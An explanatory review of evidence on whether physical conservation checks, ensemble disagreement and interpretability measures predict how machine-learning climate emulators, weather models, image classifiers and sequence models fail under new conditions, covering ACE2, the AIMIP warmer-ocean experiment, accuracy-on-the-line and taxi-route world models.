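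Over 18 passes through the training data, the necessary correction grew from 2.4 to 24.1 percent, and the network's uncorrected rainfall went from 4.0 to 19.8 percent too low. The standard conservation check did not reveal this problem, because the water budget closed to within rounding error at every step. The corrected rainfall even improved, from 1.7 to 0.5 percent too low.

Chapman and colleagues then scored the uncorrected rain and also penalised its imbalance, and the necessary correction fell below 1 percent within one pass. In four shorter trials, either change alone prevented the drift. The same formula can still reduce drizzle, as it did in FuXi. The correction changes only the total amount of rain, so a map with too much drizzle keeps the wrong pattern, which adds to the training error.

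They are concerned that the check had stopped providing information, but they do not claim that the corrected forecasts got worse. They recommend monitoring the size of the correction and the imbalance in the raw output, which can still differ between models that conserve perfectly after correction. The experiment did not test whether either measure predicts failure in a new climate.

The correction can also change what a network learns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, further trained copies of the climate emulator ACE2 with its corrections on or off, then ran each copy with and without them. In one set of three-day forecasts, the corrections reduced the drift in dry air mass from the equivalent of 13 hPa of surface pressure to less than 0.001 hPa, and the share of the globe with negative rain from a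 third to zero.

These large differences in physical consistency came with small differences in accuracy. In a larger set of forecasts, the corrected models' three-day errors were 0.7 percent lower for temperature near the ground, 0.9 percent lower for the height of the 500 hPa surface and no different for rain. Averaged over 10 and 30 days, their rain errors were about 2 percent higher. The uncorrected models did not become unstable.

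Zhang and colleagues also turned off the corrections in models trained with them. These models' one-day rain errors were 60 percent higher than those of models trained without corrections, which suggests that the networks had come to depend on the corrections. At 10 and 30 days, however, their rain errors were about 15 percent lower, although the researchers had predicted that the disadvantage would grow. These comparisons use only three training runs, and the test months are from 1940, a year included in the original ACE2's training data.

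### Conserving emulators after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide

Earlier versions of ACE2 show that a model can conserve air and water exactly and still respond wrongly when external conditions change. Clark and colleagues suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide in one such version, ACE2-SOM. The atmosphere should have changed gradually, because the ocean takes years to warm, but the emulated atmosphere jumped almost immediately to the state expected with a fully warmed ocean.

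Checks on dry air and moisture could not have revealed this, because the emulator is built to pass them. The energy check did reveal it, because the emulator's energy budget was unconstrained and visibly failed to balance.

Clark and colleagues nevertheless trace the failure to the training data. High carbon dioxide had always come with a warm ocean, so the network could not learn their separate effects. The team used a physics-based model to run nine new five-year simulations in which the ocean warmed steadily while the carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days. They found that the network needed these data to separate the two effects accurately. They also added an energy constraint, mainly to make the results easier to interpret.

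Adding such a constraint after training can increase forecast errors. Zhang and colleagues switched on the energy correction in two of these newer models that had been trained without it. One-day errors in the height of the 500 hPa surface changed by less than 0.1 percent, but 30-day errors in rain rose by 7 percent in one model and 10 percent in the other.

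## Eight climate emulators given a warmer ocean

ACE2-SOM went wrong when its developers raised carbon dioxide and let the ocean warm slowly. The opposite test warms the ocean surface and leaves carbon dioxide unchanged. Climate scientists have used it on physics-based models since the 1980s, and in 2026 six groups tried it on emulators in the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Henn and colleagues also scored the same emulators on the climate of the past 46 years, making AIMIP one of the few comparisons that can show whether results in a familiar climate correspond to failures in an unfamiliar one.

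### The AIMIP experiment

The AIMIP emulators simulate only the atmosphere and take sea surface temperature and sea ice extent from ERA5. Modellers have compared conventional models in this way since 1989. Under the rules, each group trained its emulator on data from 1979–2014 and then ran it five times from October 1978 to December 2024, which left 2015–2024 as a test.

The eight entries work in quite different ways:

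- ACE2.1-ERA5, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a variant of ACE2 and steps forward six hours at a time.
- ArchesWeather predicts daily averages. ArchesWeatherGen builds on its predictions and adds realistic random variation.
- cBottle1.3, from NVIDIA, doesn't step forward at all. It generates each weather map from random noise, guided by the ocean temperature.
- DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, predicts only a few variables. It normally runs with a learned ocean, which AIMIP replaced with the observed temperatures.
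- MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland, predicts monthly averages, one month at a time.
- NeuralGCM is Google's hybrid model, and NeuralGCM-HRD adds finer output to the same underlying simulation.

The rules barred carbon dioxide concentration as an input because it rose steadily through the training period and so indicates the date. An emulator could learn that 363 parts per million, the level in 1997, goes with a strong El Niño without learning anything about how El Niño affects the atmosphere.

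An emulator should still be able to reproduce most of the historical warming. Yermakov and colleagues point out that physics-based models do so when given observed ocean temperatures, even with carbon dioxide fixed at its pre-industrial level. A warmer ocean heats the land because warmer, moister air blows ashore and more infrared radiation reaches the ground. It also changes how quickly temperature falls with height.

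### Good climates, divergent responses

Most of the emulators reproduced the average climate of ERA5 better than GFDL-CM4, an American physics-based model, though that model had not been fitted to ERA5. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) compare average air temperatures over land for 1979–2014. Five physics-based models were between 0.86°C too cold and 2.82°C too warm, while the emulators were between 0.47°C too cold and 0.16°C too warm.

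The groups then repeated the simulation with the ocean surface 2°C warmer everywhere, and again with it 4°C warmer. No observations exist for these conditions, but physics-based models agree that the air over the ocean should warm by about as much as the water, and that the land should warm more. Henn and colleagues used GFDL-CM4's response to the 4°C warming as their reference.

The table lists the emulators' responses alongside the average land temperature biases that Landsberg and colleagues report. It omits the coarser NeuralGCM, which shares its simulation with NeuralGCM-HRD. An emulator that matched the real warming would have the same bias in both periods, so any drop in bias between the periods is warming it missed.

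| | Bias 1979–2014 (°C) | Bias 2015–2024 (°C) | Warming missed (°C) | Land when the ocean is warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | +0.07 | −0.08 | 0.15 | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | −0.19 | −0.40 | 0.21 | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather | +0.14 | −0.07 | 0.21 | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ArchesWeatherGen | +0.16 | −0.18 | 0.34 | Warms, but without the extra warming |
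| MD-1.5 | −0.47 | −1.15 | 0.68 | Cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | +0.09 | −0.60 | 0.69 | Cools |
| cBottle1.3 | +0.09 | −0.65 | 0.74 | Cools |

The three emulators that cooled the land also warmed the air over the ocean too little. Their rainfall was less obviously wrong. Like GFDL-CM4, most of the emulators predicted more rain in the wettest parts of the tropics, so someone who looked only at rainfall could have missed the failure.

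### Which earlier results matched the failures

Average bias in the training period would have been a poor guide to how the emulators would respond to a warmer ocean. ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle1.3 had smaller average biases over land than DLESyM, which responded far better. Regional errors can cancel in a land average, but Henn and colleagues also found that most emulators, including some that later cooled the land, had smaller regional errors than GFDL-CM4.

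Henn and colleagues also measured how temperature and rainfall around the world change when El Niño warms the tropical Pacific. Most emulators reproduced these changes about equally well, and slightly better than GFDL-CM4, though MD-1.5 had somewhat larger errors than the others. El Niño warms one part of the ocean, and the training data contain many examples of it. Evidently an emulator can learn that pattern without learning what happens when the whole ocean warms.

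Built-in conservation did not prevent the failure either. ACE2.1-ERA5 conserves dry air and moisture exactly, as ACE2 does, but it predicted cooling over land. NeuralGCM-HRD calculates rain from the water budget of each column of air, and it responded well. DLESyM also responded well, although Henn and colleagues describe no conservation constraint in it, and its total water can't be calculated because its output doesn't include humidity. AIMIP did not measure how well the unconstrained emulators conserve any quantity, so its results are evidence about building conservation into a model more than about using it as a check.

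The emulators' errors on the warming of 2015–2024 match their responses to a warmer ocean much better. The three that missed about 0.7°C of that warming over land are the same three that cooled the land under a warmer ocean, and none of the others missed more than 0.34°C. The match makes sense because both results depend on how the emulator passes warmth from the ocean to the land. The snowmelt constraint on climate models probably held up for a similar reason.

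The decade had to be outside the training data for this to work. ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 also had trouble reproducing the warming of 1979–2014, but cBottle1.3 reproduced the map of that warming about as well as GFDL-CM4 did. A developer who checked only the training period would probably have missed cBottle1.3's fault.

This match modestly supports response tests, but it gives little support for favoring physical checks over accuracy. The missed warming is the difference between two average errors and involves no physical law. Even the plain bias for 2015–2024 ranks the same three emulators last. Both measures were useful because they scored the emulators on a decade in which the climate had changed.

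The amount of warming was also too coarse a measure to rank the emulators that passed. ArchesWeather underestimated it by no more than DLESyM did, but did not reproduce the extra warming over land.

### How much the match can bear

Nobody predicted the land cooling from the missed warming, and the match found afterward rests on a handful of emulators. If the two related ArchesWeather models count as one, six remain, and a random ranking would put the right three at the bottom one time in 20. Henn and colleagues evaluated the historical runs on average climate, trends, response to El Niño and daily variability. With four independent measures, the chance that at least one random ranking would match is about 19 percent.

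The emulators' training data also ended at different dates, which favored some over others. DLESyM's developers used an existing version trained on data up to June 2016, which included a year and a half of the test decade. ACE2.1-ERA5's developers trained it only on data up to 2008 and used 2009–2014 to choose among versions, so part of the warming it missed may reflect older training data. Without DLESyM, the chance of a random match rises from one in 20 to one in 10.

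Chance in training may also affect the results, as it did for the copies of ACE2 that differed only in their random starting weights. AIMIP mostly tested one trained network of each design, so some of the differences in the table may come from the particular network more than from its design.

Another complication concerns what an emulator receives as the "ocean temperature" at a point in the middle of Asia. A network that works on a global grid needs some number there, and the groups chose different ones:

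| Method | Emulators | Land values in the warmer-ocean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with a constant or long-term average | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen, cBottle1.3, MD-1.5 | Unchanged |
| Interpolate from the ocean on either side | DLESyM | Warmed along with the ocean |
| Combine ocean temperature with separate land values | ACE2.1-ERA5, NeuralGCM-HRD | No fill needed |

DLESyM's good result is therefore less impressive than it looks. In its warmer-ocean runs, the input values over land were raised too. The network also receives a map of land and sea, but nothing prevents it from using the values over land, so some of the warming over its continents may come directly from them.

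In cBottle1.3, by contrast, the fill value stayed at 290 kelvin (about 17°C) while the ocean warmed around it, which created a difference between land and sea that was absent from the network's training data. This could have contributed to the cooling, but it can't be the whole explanation. The ArchesWeather models also kept their fill values fixed and did not cool the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled the land even though it needed no fill values. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as network design, must play a part.

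### Disagreement as a warning

A user running an emulator in a new climate has no correct answer to compare it with, but can check whether different runs agree. Landsberg and colleagues measured how much five emulators, leaving out cBottle1.3 and MD-1.5, differed in average land temperature each month. The variance was 0.73°C² in the training period, 0.69°C² in 2015–2024 and 1.42°C² with the ocean 2°C warmer.

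The disagreement appeared when the emulators began to fail, which gives some support to the proposal by Engelke and colleagues to treat it as a sign of unphysical states. But it gave no warning in the test decade, when ACE2.1-ERA5 was already missing much of the warming.

Differences among runs of the same emulator were a less consistent sign. The variance among ACE2.1-ERA5's five runs nearly doubled with the warmer ocean, from 2.15 to 3.93°C². In MD-1.5 the variance fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.63°C², although its land also cooled.

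### An emulator that reproduced the past and still failed

ACE2 provides a strong reason not to judge an emulator only by how well it reproduces past warming. The version that Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained on ERA5 did receive carbon dioxide as an input. Its simulation of 1940 to 2020 followed the observed warming closely, accounting for 93 percent of the variation in yearly global temperature. It did about as well in 2001–2010, which the developers had held out of training. Yet with the ocean 4°C warmer, it warmed the air over the sea only slightly and cooled the land, much as ACE2.1-ERA5 later did.

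The historical score was falsely reassuring because ocean temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together, as they did in ACE2-SOM's training data. An emulator that attributes most of the warming to carbon dioxide reproduces the past accurately but fails when the ocean warms without a rise in carbon dioxide. The held-out decade was also an easy test because the training data included years before and after it, so its carbon dioxide levels fell within the range that data covered.

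The problem becomes clear when researchers change one input at a time. Clark and colleagues tested a version of ACE2 that imitates SHiELD, an American physics-based model. They gave it the real ocean temperatures from 1979 onward but kept carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. Its global air temperature rose by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, clearly less than in SHiELD under the same conditions.

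A mild response test can also give false reassurance. Clark and colleagues trained a newer version on a wider range of climates, though still without data in which ocean temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. Near the surface, it did reasonably well on the fixed-carbon-dioxide test, but it responded inaccurately when they warmed the ocean by 4°C.

AIMIP's ban on carbon dioxide as an input made past warming a more informative test. Without that shortcut, an emulator had to get the warming trend from the ocean, and ACE2.1-ERA5 could not. Some risk of shortcuts remains because ocean temperature also has a trend. An emulator can use that trend as a weaker indicator of the date, or attribute to the ocean changes that carbon dioxide caused directly.

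### Better training data compared with an energy constraint

Clark and colleagues compared two remedies for the land cooling. They trained emulators with and without their new simulations, in which carbon dioxide changes independently of the ocean, and with and without a constraint that conserves energy. For each of the four combinations, they trained two networks with different random starting weights.

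With the new data, the emulator's response to a 4°C warmer ocean had an error of only 0.22°C relative to SHiELD. It also got the change in very heavy rain about right. The energy constraint made no consistent difference to the results of this test. The new emulator did better with less data overall, using 90 simulated years where the two earlier versions had used about 132 and 120.

This is better evidence than the AIMIP ranking because Clark and colleagues changed one thing at a time. But the new simulations warm the ocean steadily by as much as 5°C over five years, so an ocean 4°C warmer was no longer outside the training range. The result shows that training on the right examples can correct the emulator's response, but not that the emulator can extrapolate to an ocean warmer than any in its training data.

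The energy constraint helped somewhat when carbon dioxide quadrupled suddenly. Without the new data, the constraint slowed the emulator's overly fast response, but not enough to match SHiELD. With the new data, the emulator approximately conserved energy even without the constraint, as a by-product of learning the right response.

In the same experiment, enforcing a water budget turned an error in humidity into an error in rainfall. Global rainfall in the earlier ACE2-SOM fell by almost 1 mm per day after the quadrupling, roughly ten times as much as in physics-based models. Moisture in the emulated air had jumped while evaporation rose only modestly, so the conservation correction cut rainfall to make the water budget balance exactly.

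An emulator trained on simulations like Clark and colleagues' reproduces the faults of the physics-based model that generated them. Yermakov and colleagues tried to improve the response using only ERA5, without carbon dioxide as an input. They started with a newer version of ACE2 that produces ensembles and underestimated the 2015–2024 temperature trend by 0.28°C per decade. Hiding randomly chosen inputs during training reduced the shortfall to 0.18°C per decade.

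Both of those versions also represented temperature in a new way. The developers subtracted the global average surface temperature from every temperature field and supplied it as a separate input, so the network predicts only departures from the average. As with the rescaled humidity in Beucler and colleagues' convection networks, a warmer world then looks more like the training data. Yermakov and colleagues tested the two changes separately in a coarser emulator, averaging over five trained copies:

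| | Error in yearly temperature, 2015–2024 (°C) | Error in trend (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| Hidden inputs | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| Average removed | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Both | 0.17 | −0.20 |

Removing the average reduced the yearly error the most, but even with both changes the emulator warmed too slowly. These emulators apply the same corrections for dry air and moisture, so checking conservation of either could not have distinguished between them.

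Yermakov and colleagues tested them on the historical record, so it is still unclear whether they would also respond better to a much warmer ocean. That test would help show what the AIMIP match means. If missed warming and land cooling have a common cause, an emulator with a more accurate warming trend should cool the land less.

### Weather forecasts that start in another climate

A new climate can also enter a forecast model through its starting state. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The 1955 states came from ERA5, and that year was about 1.4°C colder than 2023. The 2049 states came from a physics-based climate simulation, in which that year was about 1.5°C warmer than 2023, or 2.9°C above pre-industrial levels.

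By RMSE, the models coped well. Their errors in air temperature near the surface were about as large in 2049 as in 2023, and only somewhat larger in 1955. Their average temperature told a different story. After ten days, the global drift was roughly:

| | From 1955 (°C) | From 2023 (°C) | From 2049 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 | about 0 | −0.4 |
| GraphCast | +0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

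AIFS warmed a cold climate and cooled a warm one, moving both towards the climate of its training data. Pangu-Weather cooled everywhere, but fastest in the warm climate. GraphCast appears unaffected by the warm climate only because its cooling of the land offset its warming of the tropical oceans. Its errors in total energy probably cancelled in a similar way in the tests by Kasteleyn and colleagues. Over land, all three models cooled most where 2049 was warmest relative to the present.

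Such a drift barely raises RMSE because ordinary weather errors are much larger. If a ten-day forecast has random errors of 2.5°C and no bias, adding a uniform cold bias of 0.7°C raises the RMSE only to 2.6°C (the square root of 2.5² + 0.7²). In a climate simulation, the random errors average out but the bias remains.

The 2049 data come from a simulation, so the drift could reflect a mismatch between datasets instead of the warmer climate. Rackow and colleagues checked this by starting forecasts from the same simulation's versions of 2020 and 2025, and found a strong cold bias only in 2049. The simulation may also partly explain the good RMSE, because it uses a version of ECMWF's physics-based model, and AIFS and GraphCast had both received extra training on ECMWF data.

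A model's present-day bias only partly predicted its drift in 2049. Pangu-Weather, the only model with a clear cold drift in 2023, had the largest cold drift in 2049. But AIFS had almost no drift in 2023 and still cooled in 2049.

Some of the cooling occurred because the models don't receive sea ice as an input. In the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, the simulation had lost much of its sea ice, but all three models drifted back towards temperatures typical of an ice-covered sea. Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models* that because ice, land use and ocean temperature are all changing, a model will probably work in a later climate only if it can also generalise across space. A test of spatial generalisation would be useful because developers could run it on present-day data.

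In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, a second group (Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack, 2026) tested a partly different set of models, GraphCast, AIFS, GenCast and NeuralGCM, on the same three years. RMSE again grew at a similar rate in all three climates while the average temperatures diverged. In 2049 GraphCast cooled, mainly over the northern continents in summer, and GenCast became much too warm over the southern oceans. This version of GraphCast also cooled in the global average, possibly because it was coarser and lacked the extra training on ECMWF data.

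GenCast's result is evidence against using a spectral check to predict this kind of failure. Its winds had matched the reference spectrum almost exactly in the *MAUSAM* evaluation. But in Amiramjadi and colleagues' cross-sections of the atmosphere, GenCast's 2049 forecasts lost nearly all their skill by day ten, while GraphCast, which smooths heavily, kept some skill in the tropics.

NeuralGCM drifted least. In a poster on the study, Amiramjadi and colleagues credit its conventional solver, which they think lets the model adjust physically to a new climate instead of returning to the old one. NeuralGCM also did well in AIMIP, a separate experiment. But the solver isn't its only difference from the other forecast models. It had 37 vertical levels to their 13, which probably helped in the stratosphere, where the others lost most of their skill. It also receives outside conditions such as ocean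 temperature, so part of the new climate stays in its inputs throughout the forecast.

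## Image classifiers, taxi routes and planetary orbits

Comparisons of weather emulators rarely include more than about ten models, but researchers who study image classifiers can train thousands. Their results are the best evidence that accuracy under familiar conditions predicts accuracy under new ones.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models. For each collection of images they trained many models, varying the design, the amount of data and the length of training. They scored every model on held-out images from the same collection and on images from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. In most cases the points lay close to a line:

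Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar images) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0 and 100 percent. The slope a and intercept b depend on the shift. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, a model that gets 80 percent of familiar images right gets 63 percent of the new ones right, and a model at 95 percent drops to 87 percent, so the better model stays ahead.

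R² in the table is the share of the variation in (transformed) accuracy on the new images that the line accounts for:

| Familiar images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | A second collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) | A second collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
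| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

No physical check on weather emulators has a record like those in the first four rows. The fit is also hard to attribute to one family of models, because decades-old methods fell on the same lines as modern neural networks.

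A developer can use the line to predict which model will do best, but predicting how far its accuracy will fall requires fitting a and b, which takes correctly labelled new images that the developer may not have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to estimate accuracy on the new images from how often pairs of models give the same answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement had a rank correlation with actual performance of 0.926 on one shifted dataset and 0.979 on another. The climate emulators in AIMIP also disagreed more once the ocean was warm enough for several of them to fail. Measuring agreement requires inputs from the new conditions, but not the right answers or any physical law.

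### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a medical dataset used to train models to detect tumours in patches of breast tissue. Among models that were right 95 percent of the time on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and models could evidently do well on the familiar images without learning to ignore those differences. Training on artificially altered images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

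D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently in use. The four copies of the climate emulator ACE2 that differed only in their random starting weights are a mild example.

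*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the more accurate models perform worse on new data. For a simple linear classifier, the paper proves a lower bound on the error under given conditions. A model that fits noise in its training data has to rely on something other than the real signal, and this may do no harm until the irrelevant features change.

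Researchers disagree about how rare such cases are. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular tests show a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data because the misleading shortcuts that models learn still work on the new data. If a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them, testing it on new photographs of cows in fields will not reveal this.

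Averaging can also hide a reversal, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Suppose that 80 percent of the new photographs show cows in fields and 20 percent show cows on beaches, and that the more accurate model relies more heavily on grass:

| | Familiar photographs | New, in fields | New, on beaches | All new photographs |
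|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| Model B | 90% | 88% | 40% | 78% |

Model B is better on familiar photographs and on the new ones overall, but much worse on beaches. To find real subsets of this kind, the researchers trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the most accurate models tended to get wrong. They separated out examples that were simply hard to classify, according to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

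A search through enough examples will find some reversals by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the examples found have recognisable content in common. The preprint says that the line is "often" a product of averaging, while the conference version says only that it "can be". The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it still implies that a line that holds on average may not hold for a particular group of cases, such as tropical cyclones for FourCastNet.

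High accuracy also does little to help a model detect unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares how well 56 image classifiers do this. Among those with accuracy up to about 76 percent, the more accurate ones tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Researchers can test sequence models differently, by choosing a world whose rules they know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained models to predict the next turn of a taxi ride from its start, its destination and the turns so far. One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes computed with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

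All three chose a legal next turn almost every time. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows to explain why this can be a weak test. A player who picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether the models kept track of the state of a ride, meaning its current intersection and destination:

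- The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations for both.
- The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the test measures how many of these the model identifies.

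A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each turn in it a probability above 1 percent. Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes for 6,400 journeys. The map needed streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

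Only then did they test what happens under new conditions. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination:

| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
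| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The share of legal turns did not predict these differences, whereas the compression test ranked the three models in the same order as their performance on detours. However, a random ranking of three models would match one time in six, and the most robust model could also have been identified from the training data. A detour takes the taxi to places that no shortest route to its destination would pass through but that a random walk could easily reach. Training-data coverage therefore explains much of the result, as it did with the cyclones.

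Two models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games, give some further support. They did similarly well on the usual tests, including whether their moves were legal, but only the model trained on artificial games did well on compression and distinction. When the experimenters forced unexpected moves, that model kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship model failed immediately. Here too, the models differed in their training data.

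### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had incoherent maps, and that this made them fragile. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a very good map inside the random-walk model. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its internal state with at least 90 percent accuracy. To check that the model used this information, they changed the position encoded in its internal state to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model then usually made the correct move from the new position.

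The model had trouble because it sometimes failed to keep track of its location on the map. Its training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, but the journeys used to reconstruct the map had a median length of 32 moves. Late in a long ride, the internal signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout the ride, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on a detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent.

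This also changes how to interpret the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the model had located both routes correctly, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model had difficulty continuing the routes. As the researchers moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17 and illegal moves became more common. The test was partly measuring failure on long rides, which makes its match with failure on detours less surprising. It gave a useful warning but suggested the wrong cause, and a developer who tried to improve the map in response would have been fixing something that already worked.

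A measurement on ordinary rides did better. The table shows the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify reliably from each model's internal state:

| Model | Intersections identified | Long journeys with no illegal move | Success despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
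| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, with an added training objective | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The order matches perfectly, but the last three models are almost tied in the first column. Beckmann and colleagues report seven internal measures, and all of them separate the random-walk models from the others, as the training data alone would. If the measures otherwise ranked the models at random and independently, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one matched the whole order.

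### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A computer search for a formula that fitted the model's answers gave a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not depend on distance at all. A reference model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

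This is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the physical law behind the data. The model failed at a new task, but Vafa and colleagues did not test its orbit predictions under new conditions, so the result does not show that lacking the law makes those predictions fail.

Their Othello experiments come closer to showing that a check can predict performance on other tasks. The researchers trained five model designs on small datasets of artificial answers that depended only on the state of the board. A model that had learned to represent the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often different answers for different positions. The designs that did this best also learned three new tasks better, including judging which player had more pieces. But the check and the new tasks are similar tests, because both involve learning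 something new about the board.

The orbit model may have missed Newton's law because it had an easier way to predict. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained models on simpler orbits and varied how many earlier positions each could use. They then tested how well they could read physical quantities from the models' internal states:

| Earlier positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
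|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to the orbit so far and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done, while a model given only two has to work out the force. Models that could use more positions predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. The model with the less accurate representation of force would therefore have scored higher on an accuracy benchmark.

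Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with situations unlike its training data. A natural test would be a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, because Newton's law still applies to it but its path is not an ellipse. They did not run such a test, so it is unclear whether the more physical model is also more robust.

### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

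Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did test whether internal structure predicts behaviour under new conditions, and they removed accuracy as a competing explanation. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols, a string of length n could be valid under either of two rules:

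- Counting requires o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting requires o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but they are not properly nested. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data, so the counting rule and the nesting rule both fit that data perfectly, a clear case of underspecification. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time, and 18 judged a string by its first symbol alone.

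The researchers then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the string contributes to the network's answer. In some networks, one unit's attention distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those that had such a unit when tested on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule, 68 percent had such a unit. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because most two-layer networks tended to follow the nesting rule anyway.

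A fairer measure is the chance that a predictor ranks a random network that follows the nesting rule above a random one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues calculated it for networks that they had not used to fit the predictors:

| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |
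| Presence of the attention unit | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For networks trained in familiar ways, the training settings were a more useful predictor than attention inside the network. For networks trained with new settings, the settings were almost useless as a predictor, while attention kept much of its value. Attention meets all the conditions for a useful warning because it was measured before the shift, distinguished between the networks, and added information to an accuracy score that was the same for nearly all of them. A similar attention pattern scored 0.76 in 79 language models that had learned to turn English statements into questions.

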